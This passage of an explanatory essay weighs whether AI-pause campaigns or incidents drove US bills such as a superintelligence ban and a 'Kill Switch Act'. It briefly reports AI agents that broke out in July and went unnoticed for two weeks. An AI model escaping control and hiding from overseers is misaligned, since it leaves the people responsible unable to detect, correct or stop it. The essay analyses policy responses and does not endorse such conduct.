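The companies' earlier promises suggest that statements alone deserve little weight. Sanders's office noted that Anthropic promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic later dropped its pledge to halt. Meta and OpenAI can still say that their conditions for stopping have not been met, because each company mostly judges this for itself.

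### Campaigns, incidents and insiders

The case for the campaigns' influence depends on how early they were. The Future of Life Institute called for a halt in 2023 and a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025, long before any prominent American politician did. Sunak quoted one of the campaign texts and Sanders's office cited another. By September 2026, lawmakers who wanted drastic action had a demand that thousands of experts had already signed, and could cite polls on it that campaigners had paid for.

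The political scientist John Kingdon suggested how this can work in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Advocates keep promoting a proposal while few people are interested, and have it ready when an event makes the problem urgent, much as opponents of GM crops seem to have done when Europe's food scares came. In this account, the event creates an opportunity that the campaign can't, but without the campaign that opportunity might pass or lead to a different law.

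The rival explanation is that politicians would have acted much as they did without any petition. The July break-in was frightening enough on its own, and Sanders and Casar gave it more space in their announcement than they gave any campaign. The insiders' warnings in September came from company employees, who would have been just as credible if PauseAI had never existed. Sanders, who also proposed a tax on AI companies' stock in June, had long opposed powerful corporations and needed little persuading to oppose these. Voters were worried about jobs and data centres, which already affect them.

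Coxon and Sanders could have got their ideas from the campaigns, directly or through colleagues, but they could equally have got them from the researchers who influenced the campaigns. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the extinction statement and also gave many interviews about the danger. Nobody can say how much of their influence is due to the organisations that collected their signatures.

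The two bills provide a rough way to separate these explanations. If incidents alone had prompted the bills, both should aim mainly to prevent similar incidents. The Kill Switch Act fits that description, because an off switch, incident reports and compulsory testing are natural responses to agents that escape and go unnoticed for two weeks. But the agents that broke out in July were far from superintelligent, so the permanent ban on superintelligence in Sanders's bill looks more like the work of the campaigners, or at least of the researchers whose warnings they spread.
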